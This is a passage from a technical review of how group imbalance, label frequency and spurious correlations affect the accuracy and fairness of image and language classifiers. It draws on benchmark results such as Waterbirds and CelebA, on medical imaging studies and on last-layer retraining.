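The most practical test used two foundation models, which are large general-purpose models adaptable to specific tasks. CheXagent was trained on X-rays and text, and RAD-DINO on images alone, each with more than a million images. Alloula and colleagues passed MIMIC-CXR images through each model and trained a single classification layer on 16,000 of the resulting embeddings, with three runs per mix.

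In both models, imaging attributes such as view and scanner type had the highest separation, followed by age, sex and ethnicity. Under the hypothesis, balancing views and scanners should therefore be a developer's first priority, and the results matched this prediction. Compared with training on only one type of image, an even split raised average accuracy for the imaging groups by more than two points with CheXagent and more than three with RAD-DINO. Balancing sex or race made almost no difference. The correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

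A developer would normally gain less than in this comparison, because few real datasets contain only one view. MIMIC-CXR is already 65% frontal, and moving to an even split from there would probably change accuracy much less than starting from 100% frontal. Base rates also differ between views and between scanners, so part of the gain could come from a more suitable label frequency.

Sex and age were more separated in the foundation models than in the model trained only to detect effusion, presumably because a general-purpose model has to encode many features that a single task does not need. Separation therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so an estimate made with one model may not apply to another, even for the same patients and disease.

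These experiments grouped patients coarsely, as white or non-white and as over or under 60. Alloula and colleagues caution that level accuracy for white and non-white patients does not show that the ethnic mix is irrelevant. The non-white group combines several populations, and accuracy for one of them could depend on its share of the data while the group's average stays level.

### Separable groups and biased labels

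Separability also affects what happens when the labels of one group are wrong. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, studied underdiagnosis, in which doctors miss a disease more often in one group, so that some sick patients appear in the data as healthy. They describe a model's prediction as a weighted average:

prediction for an image = sum over groups of (chance that the image belongs to the group) × (prediction for that group)

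If the image reveals the patient's group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group. It then learns to miss the disease in the underdiagnosed group while remaining accurate for the other. If the image gives no clue to the group, the model has to use one rule for everyone. The correct labels of one group then dilute the errors in the other, and any remaining harm falls on both equally, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

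Jones and colleagues measured separability by training a network to predict the group from the image for 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, in skin images, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in MIMIC-CXR. They then relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive training images as negative, trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on unaltered data.

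The wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy for either group when the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. When the AUC was higher, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group and mostly held steady for the other group. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy fell significantly for the correctly labelled group too. Jones and colleagues suggest that the model learned separate rules for men and women, which left fewer images for learning each rule.

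Every combination above the 0.9 threshold came from chest X-rays, and every combination below it came from skin or retinal images. The contrast might therefore reflect dataset size or the nature of the tasks, as well as separability. The theory gives a good reason to expect the result, but a comparison within one type of image would be stronger evidence.

The experiment also kept each group's share fixed. The relabelling cut one group's recorded base rate by a quarter, which lowered the label frequency and changed the correlation between group and label. The results explain when a model reproduces an error in one group's labels, but not whether it needs more examples of that group.

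How easily a network can identify a group depends on the attribute and the type of image. Jones and colleagues predicted race slightly better than age from chest X-rays, but on tissue slides age was easier to predict than race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) reports average AUCs across organs of 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for self-reported race. Balancing the training data by demographic group lowered these AUCs by only 0.006, 0.007 and 0.018, respectively.

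The two measures of separability can differ sharply. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from MIMIC-CXR images, with an AUC of 0.986, but the slope for sex in that dataset was only 0.004 when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. In HAM10000, sex was much harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.723, but the slope was 0.058. Differences in dataset size may explain some of this contrast.

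Another reason is that an image can contain information about group membership that a disease classifier does not use. Jones and colleagues froze their trained disease classifiers and retrained only the last layer to predict the group. When the disease labels were correct, the amount of group information in the embeddings had no significant association with the amount in the images. When one group's labels were wrong, the association was significant, because group membership then helped the model predict the recorded label. A developer who wants to know whether a group's share will matter should therefore measure how well the groups separate in the embeddings of the model to be fine-tuned, because a network trained to identify the group may use information that this model ignores.

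## What changes when group membership is correlated with the label?

When one group has the positive label more often than another, a classifier can lower its average error by recognising the group, even if group membership has nothing to do with what the label describes. Changing this correlation therefore changes the best prediction for a given image. Changing only the mix of groups usually doesn't, and it affects accuracy mainly because the data or the model is limited.

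### How an attribute shifts the odds

Let q₁ be an attribute's share of the positive examples and q₀ its share of the negatives. (The opening section called them p and q, which the scaling model also uses for its exponents.) If the attribute is independent of the other evidence once the label is known, Bayes' theorem gives the odds of a positive label as a product:

odds of positive = f / (1 − f) × likelihood ratio × q₁ / q₀

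Here f is the label frequency, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the other evidence is among positives than among negatives. The logarithms of the factors add, so seeing the attribute shifts the log-odds by log(q₁/q₀). An ideal classifier, one with the lowest possible error on data like its training set, makes exactly this shift.

For men in CelebA, q₁ is 5.7% and q₀ is 48.3%. The ratio is 0.118, so being male divides the odds of "blond" by about 8.4, while being female multiplies them by 1.8. If the hair in a photograph is so ambiguous that the first two factors give even odds, the ideal classifier puts the probability of "blond" at 11% for a man and 65% for a woman. Using gender this way lowers the classifier's overall error because blond men are rare, but it misclassifies more of them.

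Balancing the labels changes the label frequency f but not q₁/q₀. With equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces, 11% of the men and 65% of the women would be blond, so gender would still predict hair colour. If men make up the same fraction of blond and non-blond faces, q₁/q₀ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so there is no shift at any label frequency.

The shift rarely changes the answer when the other evidence is strong. If the first two factors give odds of 100 to 1 for "blond", a man's odds are still 12 to 1. The shift is also smaller when the input is only weak evidence of the attribute. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, so knowing the group changes the odds by a factor of 9. If the only visible sign of the group is a cue present in 60% of A's images and 40% of B's, seeing it changes the odds by a factor of only 1.4.

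Experiments on breast MRI scans suggest that an attribute correlated with the label does more harm when it is easy to detect in the image. *SpurBreast* (2025) compares networks trained on datasets in which different attributes correlate with the label. When the attribute was magnetic field strength or vertical alignment, networks had near-perfect validation accuracy but only about 50% test accuracy. Correlations with ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery did much less harm, presumably because these attributes are harder to detect in a scan. The datasets may also differ in size or label frequency, so the comparison is only suggestive.

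### Why a group-mix change works differently

If group and label are uncorrelated, changing the group mix leaves q₁/q₀ at 1. Accuracy can still depend on the mix when data are limited, as in the scaling model, or when the fine-tuned model has too little capacity to learn a good rule for each group. In the second case, minimising the average loss favours the larger group.

Group proportions can also affect accuracy when the groups need different rules but the input does not identify the group. Suppose a feature appears in 80% of group A's positives and 20% of its negatives, but in 40% of group B's positives and 60% of its negatives. Half of each group is positive, so the overall label frequency stays at 50% regardless of the group proportions. With equal numbers from each group, the feature is more common among positives overall (60% against 40%), so the best classifier predicts positive when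 the feature is present and negative when it is absent, which gets 80% of A right. If A's share drops to 10%, the feature is more common among negatives (56% against 44%), so the best rule reverses and accuracy on A falls to 20%.

Yang and colleagues use a more general form of the odds calculation. They divide the input into core features, which determine the label, and attributes. They compare an attribute's frequency among examples with the same core features, so they don't have to assume that the attribute is independent of the other evidence. They trace the harm from both spurious correlations and attribute imbalance to the attribute term in their formula. But as they note for "benign" attributes, that term is 1 when the attribute is independent of the label, however rare the attribute is. A purely uneven group mix must therefore cause harm in one of the other ways.

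### A correlation change with everything else fixed

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used artificial data with the same proportions as the opening section's example of a correlation change. Each of the 3,000 training examples had 100 very noisy features that depended on the label and 100 cleaner ones that depended on the attribute. The two cells where attribute and label matched were always equal in size, as were the two where they did not match. Each label and each group therefore stayed at 50% of the data while the correlation varied.

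The noise levels are known, so the ideal classifier's error can be calculated from the formula. If the cells are equal in size, its error is 16% in each. If 90% of the examples have an attribute that matches their label, the shift of log 9 cuts the error in the matching cells to 2% but raises it to 54% in the others. Average error on data with the same correlation falls from 16% to 7%, so a developer who looks only at the average would see an improvement.

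The researchers trained logistic regression models of different sizes on random combinations of these features. They weighted the examples so that all four cells counted equally, which in principle cancels the shift. The lowest worst-cell error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit every training example. The largest models had a worst-cell error of about 55%, close to what the formula gives without weights. These models did very well on the matching cells, which indicates that they relied on the attribute and memorised the exceptions.

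When all four cells were the same size, the large models had a lower worst-cell error than any small one. A stronger correlation raised that error in both small and large models. Even a weak correlation can affect predictions, which is consistent with the formula, where the shift shrinks gradually as q₁ and q₀ approach each other. In tests that included skin-cancer images, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) found that models picked up correlations even when the training bias was low. The models also learned features that did not depend on the correlation, but still used the spurious ones when test images contained them.

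### Four standard benchmarks

Most research on spurious correlations uses natural or semi-natural datasets in which labels and groups are both imbalanced and group membership is correlated with the label. Four of these datasets are especially common.

| Dataset and attribute | Label | With attribute | Without attribute | Attribute's share of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, male | Blond | 1,387 | 22,880 | 5.7% |
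| | Not blond | 66,874 | 71,629 | 48.3% |
| Waterbirds, land background | Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 5.0% |
| | Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 95.0% |
| MultiNLI, negation word | Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 | 16.3% |
| | Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 | 2.2% |
| | Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 | 2.9% |
| Civil Comments, mentions an identity | Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 | 58.3% |
| | Not toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 | 37.9% |

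Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) give the full cell counts in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. Idrissi and colleagues list the same numbers with the two bird labels apparently swapped.

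In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often made contradictions by adding words such as "never" or "nobody", so a negation word multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by 7.4. In bird images, a land background divides the odds of the label "waterbird" by 19. In online comments, mentioning an identity, such as a religion or sexual orientation, multiplies the odds of the label "toxic" by only 1.5.

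Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each image dataset and BERT on MultiNLI. With ordinary training, average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% respectively. The models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every cell correctly, so they fitted the rare cells but generalised poorly to them. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting every training image. Worst-group accuracy then fell to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell only to 95.7%.

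These figures don't isolate the harm from the correlation, because waterbirds on land are a small group and also belong to the rarer label, which makes up 23% of the images.

### Class-balanced and group-balanced training compared

Idrissi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of group composition by comparing class-balanced training, which gives every label equal weight, with group-balanced training, which gives every class-group cell equal weight. Both equalise the label frequencies, but only group-balanced training also equalises the attribute's shares within each label, so comparing them tests the effect of group composition at fixed label frequencies.

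The researchers balanced the data either by changing how often they drew each example (sampling weights) or by subsampling. They fine-tuned the same types of model as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, with five runs per setting. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Class-balanced, weights | Group-balanced, weights | Class-balanced, subsampled | Group-balanced, subsampled |
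|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 79.9 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Civil Comments | 61.3 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 51.2 | 71.8 |

With sampling weights, going from class balance to group balance raised worst-group accuracy by 1.4 points on CelebA, 1.5 on Waterbirds, 1.6 on MultiNLI and 4.5 on Civil Comments. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.6 to 2.2 points, so only the Civil Comments gain is clearly larger than the noise.

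Balancing the labels improved worst-group accuracy about as much as then balancing the groups. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four datasets with ordinary training, 76.2% with class-balanced weights and 78.4% with group-balanced weights. Someone who compared only ordinary training with group-balanced weights would attribute the whole 4.9-point gain to group balance, although more than half of it came from balancing the labels.

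Subsampling produced larger gains (5.7, 6.7, 4.0 and 20.6 points, in the same order), but the two training sets also differ in ways other than the correlation.

| Dataset | Attribute's share after class balancing | Subset size, class- / group-balanced | Smallest cell, class- / group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 27% | 48,534 / 5,548 | 1,387 / 1,387 |
| Waterbirds | 50% | 2,226 / 224 | about 56 / 56 |
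| MultiNLI | 7% | 205,866 / 9,126 | about 1,515 / 1,521 |
| Civil Comments | 48% | 61,030 / 50,924 | about 11,560 / 12,731 |

Group balancing always brings the attribute's share to 50%. In CelebA and MultiNLI, this changes both the share and the correlation, so we cannot separate their effects. In Waterbirds and Civil Comments, the share is already at or near 50% after class balancing, so going from class balancing to group balancing changes almost nothing but the correlation.

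Waterbirds is the most informative case. In both subsets, the two labels are equally common, as are the two backgrounds, and each rare cell has about 56 images. The group-balanced subset differs only in leaving out about 2,000 images of birds on their usual background. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7 points higher with this subset, even though it is a tenth of the size. The scaling model predicts the opposite, because reducing the total while keeping the same number of examples from the worst cell should increase that cell's error. The natural explanation is that removing the correlation between label and background improved accuracy.

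LaBonte and colleagues point out that class-balanced subsampling discards about 70% of the landbirds on water, an already small group. This loss could explain why the method did worse on Waterbirds than class-balanced weights, but not why group-balanced subsampling did better, since it keeps just as few landbirds on water.

The 20.6-point gain on Civil Comments is too large to be a plausible effect of the correlation alone. Mentioning an identity changes the odds of a toxic label by a factor of only 1.5, and the two subsets are similar in size and composition. The gain is large mainly because class-balanced subsampling reached only 51.2%, compared with 67.5% for class-balanced weights. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling by class can leave out most of the worst group. But about 11,560 comments would remain even in the smallest of the four cells, although comments about a particular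 identity could still become scarce.

MultiNLI can be used to gauge the noise in these results. Its three labels are almost equally common, so class-balanced subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, and class-balanced weights change almost nothing. Ordinary training and the two class-balanced methods are therefore nearly the same procedure, but their worst-group accuracies were 67.6%, 68.0% and 64.9%. This three-point spread is a good reason not to read much into the smaller gains.

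The criterion for choosing training settings also affected the comparison. For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell to 63.1% for class-balanced weights and 61.2% for group-balanced weights, reversing their order. Group-balanced subsampling still outperformed class-balanced subsampling, at 68.4% against 45.2%.

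Even when the correlation is unchanged, the harm it does depends heavily on the training settings. Ordinary training reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds cell in this study, but only 63.7% in the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. They also chose settings by worst-group accuracy, but searched a narrower range. When ordinary training already does well on the worst cell, balancing the groups has less room to improve accuracy there.

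### Separating uneven groups from correlations

If a correlation shifts the log-odds and an uneven mix does not, the two should need different remedies. Yang and colleagues tested this by splitting each network into a feature extractor and a final classification layer, then balancing the training data for one part at a time. They sorted their datasets by the dominant type of imbalance and averaged the changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

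| Dominant imbalance | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Missing attribute values | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

The first two rows fit the log-odds account. A last layer can cancel a shift by giving less weight to features that reveal the attribute. When only the group mix changes, there is no shift to cancel, so any improvement has to come from better features for the rare group. But balancing the features gained only 1.1 points.

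This experiment also changed label frequencies, and the 11.9-point gain under class imbalance indicates how much that can matter. CelebA, for example, has both a spurious correlation and uneven labels, so part of the 8.1-point gain may come from the change in label frequencies.

Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance only, which is debatable. They measure spurious correlation with normalised mutual information, which averages over all examples. Calculated from the cell counts, it is about 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.11 for CelebA. MultiNLI scores low largely because only 7% of its pairs contain a negation word. For those pairs, the odds shift nearly as much as they do for men in CelebA.

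Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separately varied how often an attribute occurred, which they call "low-data drift", and how strongly it correlated with the label. When some attribute values were rare, pre-training on ImageNet was the most consistently helpful method. When attribute and label were correlated, the best method was to generate new training images with CycleGAN, a network that can change an image's attribute while keeping the rest. This would be expected if rare groups suffer mainly from a lack of data, which pre-training can partly make up for, and correlations do harm mainly through unequal group shares. However, both methods helped with both problems, so the difference was one of degree.

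The separation is incomplete because the label frequency can change along with the attribute frequency. Wiles and colleagues varied the correlation by adding different numbers of uncorrelated examples to a fixed set of correlated ones, so the dataset grew as the correlation weakened.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended this design to combinations of shifts, using 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test sets. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it largely determined the overall difficulty. A method that helped with one type of shift also tended to help with the others, which is in some tension with the finding of Yang and colleagues that existing methods improve results only for certain types. In this benchmark too, low-data drift changes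 more than the group mix. In one example, red shapes are rare and the mix of shapes among them is uneven, so colour gives some information about the label.

### Biased teachers and newer models

Equal shares remove the shift only if the labels are correct. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies strong models fine-tuned on labels from a weaker "teacher" model. When the teacher was trained on group-balanced data, the strong model improved more over the teacher as the minority share of the strong model's training data increased. But when the teacher's training data contained the spurious correlation, the improvement shrank as that share approached 50%. This is likely because the teacher mislabels many minority examples, which puts the correlation back into the labels. Label frequencies can also change with the group mix, because the teacher assigns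 the labels.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models fine-tuned on data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%.

Results from the standard benchmarks may not carry over to newer image models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still evaluates its method on all four, using ResNet-50 and BERT. But *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three more recent types of image model, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the correlation in Waterbirds at all. This side observation, which led the researchers to drop Waterbirds from one test, is weak evidence that such models resist spurious correlations in general. It is compatible with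 the odds formula, because a model whose features identify the bird with near certainty gains little from the background.

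## Can a rebalanced fine-tuning set undo what the model learned in pre-training?

Fine-tuning starts from weights learned from other data. If gender and hair colour were correlated in the pre-training data, or one kind of soap was missing from it, the fine-tuned model may treat groups unequally even when the fine-tuning set is balanced. Rebalancing could still help. With enough new examples, fine-tuning may overwrite the unwanted features, or the last layer may learn to give them less weight.

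### When pre-trained bias survives

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA as a deliberately biased starting point. For comparison, they trained three control networks to detect hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 CelebA images to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

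The gender-trained network ended up no more biased than the most biased control for seven of the attributes, but it was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. Wang and Russakovsky looked for what set these four apart and found that bias carried over more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning images.

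They measured the correlation as women's share of the images that have the attribute. To measure visibility, they trained a network on images where the attribute and gender always went together, then tested it on every combination of the two to see which it had learned. In a regression on 22 observations, both factors had a significant effect, but the estimates were imprecise (95% confidence intervals of 0.53 to 3.85 for correlation and 0.27 to 2.34 for visibility).

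With enough fine-tuning images, the bias no longer depended on which pre-trained network the researchers used, though it had not necessarily disappeared. For earrings, the gender-trained and control networks had about the same bias after around 512 images. For eyebags, which are less visible and more strongly correlated with gender, this took around 4,096. A network trained from random weights was less biased, but much less accurate when data were scarce.

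More fine-tuning data does not always help. Wang and Russakovsky ran a similar test on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, selecting images in which the objects strongly predicted gender. The difference in bias between gender-trained and control networks grew when they increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They suggest that the fine-tuning data were so skewed that the gender features the network already had remained useful.

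### Changing the correlation in the fine-tuning set

Wang and Russakovsky then tested whether a different fine-tuning set could reduce the bias. In the test set, women made up 20% of the images labelled as showing eyebags. The researchers varied this share in the fine-tuning set by selecting different images or reweighting the ones they had. The table gives results for MoCo, a network pre-trained on unlabelled photographs, after fine-tuning on 1,024 images.

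| Women's share of positives | AUC, new images | Bias, new images | AUC, reweighted | Bias, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Adding new images to raise the proportion from 20% to 30% cut the bias by 41% without lowering AUC. Reweighting cut it by 24%. With only 128 images, reducing the bias required larger changes to the proportions.

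Wang and Russakovsky changed the correlation while keeping the dataset size fixed and the numbers of men and women equal. They do not report how many images were positive at each setting, so label frequencies may have changed too. That probably matters little, because a uniform shift in scores does not affect AUC, and they set each decision threshold so that the fraction of images the model labelled positive matched the true fraction.

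The odds formula from the previous section predicts an improvement of about this size. If half the images are positive, being a woman divides the odds of eyebags by 4 when women make up 20% of the positives, by 2.3 when they make up 30%, and by 1.5 when they make up 40%. Raising women's share from 20% to 30% thus reduces the shift in log-odds by 39%, and raising it to 40% reduces the shift by 71%. The measured bias fell by 41% and 89%. Much of the original bias probably came from the fine-tuning data rather than from pre-training. The experiment is good evidence that a modest change in the fine-tuning set can make a model fairer, but the convergence results are more direct evidence that fine-tuning overwrites pre-trained bias.

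The results on COCO were less regular. For chairs, a network pre-trained on pictures of places had an AUC of 0.84 and a bias of −0.024, while MoCo had an AUC of 0.81 and a bias of −0.015. Both biases were small even before rebalancing. Raising women's share of the chair images from 20% to 40% reduced the first network's bias to −0.002 and left its AUC at 0.84, so the developer no longer had to choose between accuracy and fairness.

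### Kinds of example missing from pre-training

The second half of the paper is about under-representation. The groups are two kinds of positive example, such as blond and brown hair under a combined label of "light hair". For each of 12 such pairs, Wang and Russakovsky used a separate collection of faces to pre-train one network to recognise only the first kind and another to recognise only the second. They then fine-tuned both networks on the same CelebA images, with equal numbers of each kind among the positives.

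Networks did better on a kind of image that was in their pre-training data. With 128 fine-tuning images, their AUC on that kind was on average 0.124 higher than the AUC of networks pre-trained only on the other kind. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the advantage shrank to 0.036 but was still statistically significant.

The researchers then made the unfamiliar kind 10% of the positives and asked how far they had to raise its share to make up for its absence from pre-training. Raising the share to 30% was enough in 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images and in 8 of the 12 with 1,024 images.

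Only the make-up of the positives changed, so label frequency stayed fixed if the number of positives did, but the paper does not report whether it did. The change most resembles a shift in disease severity among patients with the same diagnosis. It is not a change in group mix or correlation in the usual sense, because only the positives are divided into the two kinds.

A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed in homes around the world. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks to recognise 15 objects using 128 images, 90% of them from COCO, whose photographs are mostly from richer regions. On Dollar Street test images, the correct object was among the top five predictions 8.4% of the time for a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and 13.1% for one pre-trained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse collection. When Dollar Street's share of the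 fine-tuning set rose from 10% to 20%, the ImageNet network's accuracy rose to 21.7%.

So about 13 extra images did more than switching to the more diverse pre-training set. But all three figures are strangely low. Random guessing among only 15 objects would put the right one in the top five a third of the time, so the networks may have chosen from a longer list. The paper also doesn't report whether the mix of objects stayed the same when Dollar Street images replaced COCO images. I give this result less weight than the CelebA experiments.

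### Refitting only the last layer

If the useful features are already in the network, a developer may not need to change them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a method called deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the whole network by ordinary training on the original, imbalanced data.
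2. Freeze every layer except the last, and use the frozen layers to compute embeddings for a held-out set of examples with known groups.
3. Discard held-out examples until every class-group cell is the same size.
4. Throw away the old last layer and fit a new one to the remaining embeddings. This is a logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

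On the four standard benchmarks, the method greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy slightly (all figures in percent).

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, refitted | Average, ordinary training | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
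| Civil Comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Giving every cell the same number of examples also makes the labels equally common, so label frequencies were not held fixed, and some of the 41-point gain on CelebA must come from the higher frequency of "blond" in the refit. MultiNLI is a cleaner test because its three labels were almost equally common from the start, so its 8.8-point gain comes from the change in group proportions or from the refitting procedure.

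The ordinary networks were also weak baselines. Refitting gains only about 7 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA over the ordinary networks trained by Idrissi and colleagues.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, present strong evidence that most of the gain from refitting the last layer on held-out data comes from rebalancing the groups. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy sharply when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, but was no better than ordinary training when both sets had the same group balance. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the gain came from using held-out examples, whose embeddings the network has not had a chance to fit.

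Even when the groups are balanced, however, fresh examples seem to matter. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on Civil Comments, compared with 88.3% and 70.1% when they used held-out data.

### What the frozen features contain

The success of refitting implies that the network had already learned the features it needed but gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing Waterbirds networks on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on data in which background and label matched 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the match was 100%, so that the training data contained no waterbirds on land, accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey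 ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did little better on the grey images, at 95.5%.

Useful features can survive in a network even when it doesn't use them. In one set of artificial images, the top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed an object that was harder to recognise and determined the label. Networks trained only on images whose halves matched got every image wrong for at least one mismatched combination. Refitting the last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed a digit or an item of clothing. It failed when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

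*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) compares the features learned by different training methods by refitting each model's last layer on balanced data. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% before refitting, while group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing cell, reached 90.6%. After refitting, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across all the datasets, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after refitting. These methods therefore seem to help mostly by improving the last layer.

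Izmailov and colleagues used NIH chest X-rays, among other datasets, to test refitting. The task was to detect pneumothorax, and the spurious feature was the chest drain. Refitting often failed to improve performance on this dataset, and they suggest that the network was already weighting its features properly.

### Is the spurious feature really gone?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on Waterbirds and on skin lesions from the ISIC archive. The archive's coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images in the validation and test sets to fill the otherwise empty group of malignant images with patches.

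| Cell | Ordinary training | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The replication clearly succeeded on Waterbirds, where the effect of the background on accuracy shrank from 24 points to 3 for waterbirds and from 13 to 4 for landbirds.

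The rise in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% on skin lesions overstates the improvement. Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before refitting, which was malignant lesions without a patch. After refitting, the lowest accuracy was 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch. The frequency of malignant lesions also rose from 12% in training to 50% in the refit. Among images without a patch, sensitivity rose by 21 points but specificity fell by 17, so balanced accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of the reported gain seems to come from the change in label frequency.

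The 98.6% for malignant lesions with pasted patches is also suspicious. In the refitting data, every pasted patch was on a malignant image and every real patch was on a benign one, so the new last layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues also found that the refit had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero for skin lesions and 65% for Waterbirds. Heat maps of individual neurons indicated that the refit had dropped many neurons that responded only to patches or image edges. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and a last layer can only keep or discard such a neuron as a whole. The evidence is a handful of example images, and the researchers warn that heat maps may be inaccurate.

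*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces much of this mixing to global average pooling, a step in many image networks that averages each feature over the whole image just before the last layer. The bird and the background occupy different parts of the image, but averaging merges their features. The paper proposes replacing this step with an attention mechanism, which can weight some regions more than others, and retraining it along with the last layer.

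Useful features may also disappear before they reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier to features selected from every layer. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with the last layer's features alone on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and HAM10000 (69.7% versus 67.3%), but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%). The standard deviation for HAM10000 was about two points, so only the CelebA gain is convincing. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the early layers seem to add little.

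### Balanced fine-tuning of medical models

Medical foundation models are a harder test, because the task depends on features that models may not learn from ordinary photographs. In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned all layers of six models to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert X-rays. Some models were pre-trained on photographs and others on chest X-rays. The researchers used test sets with the same disease prevalence in every group and measured the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups.

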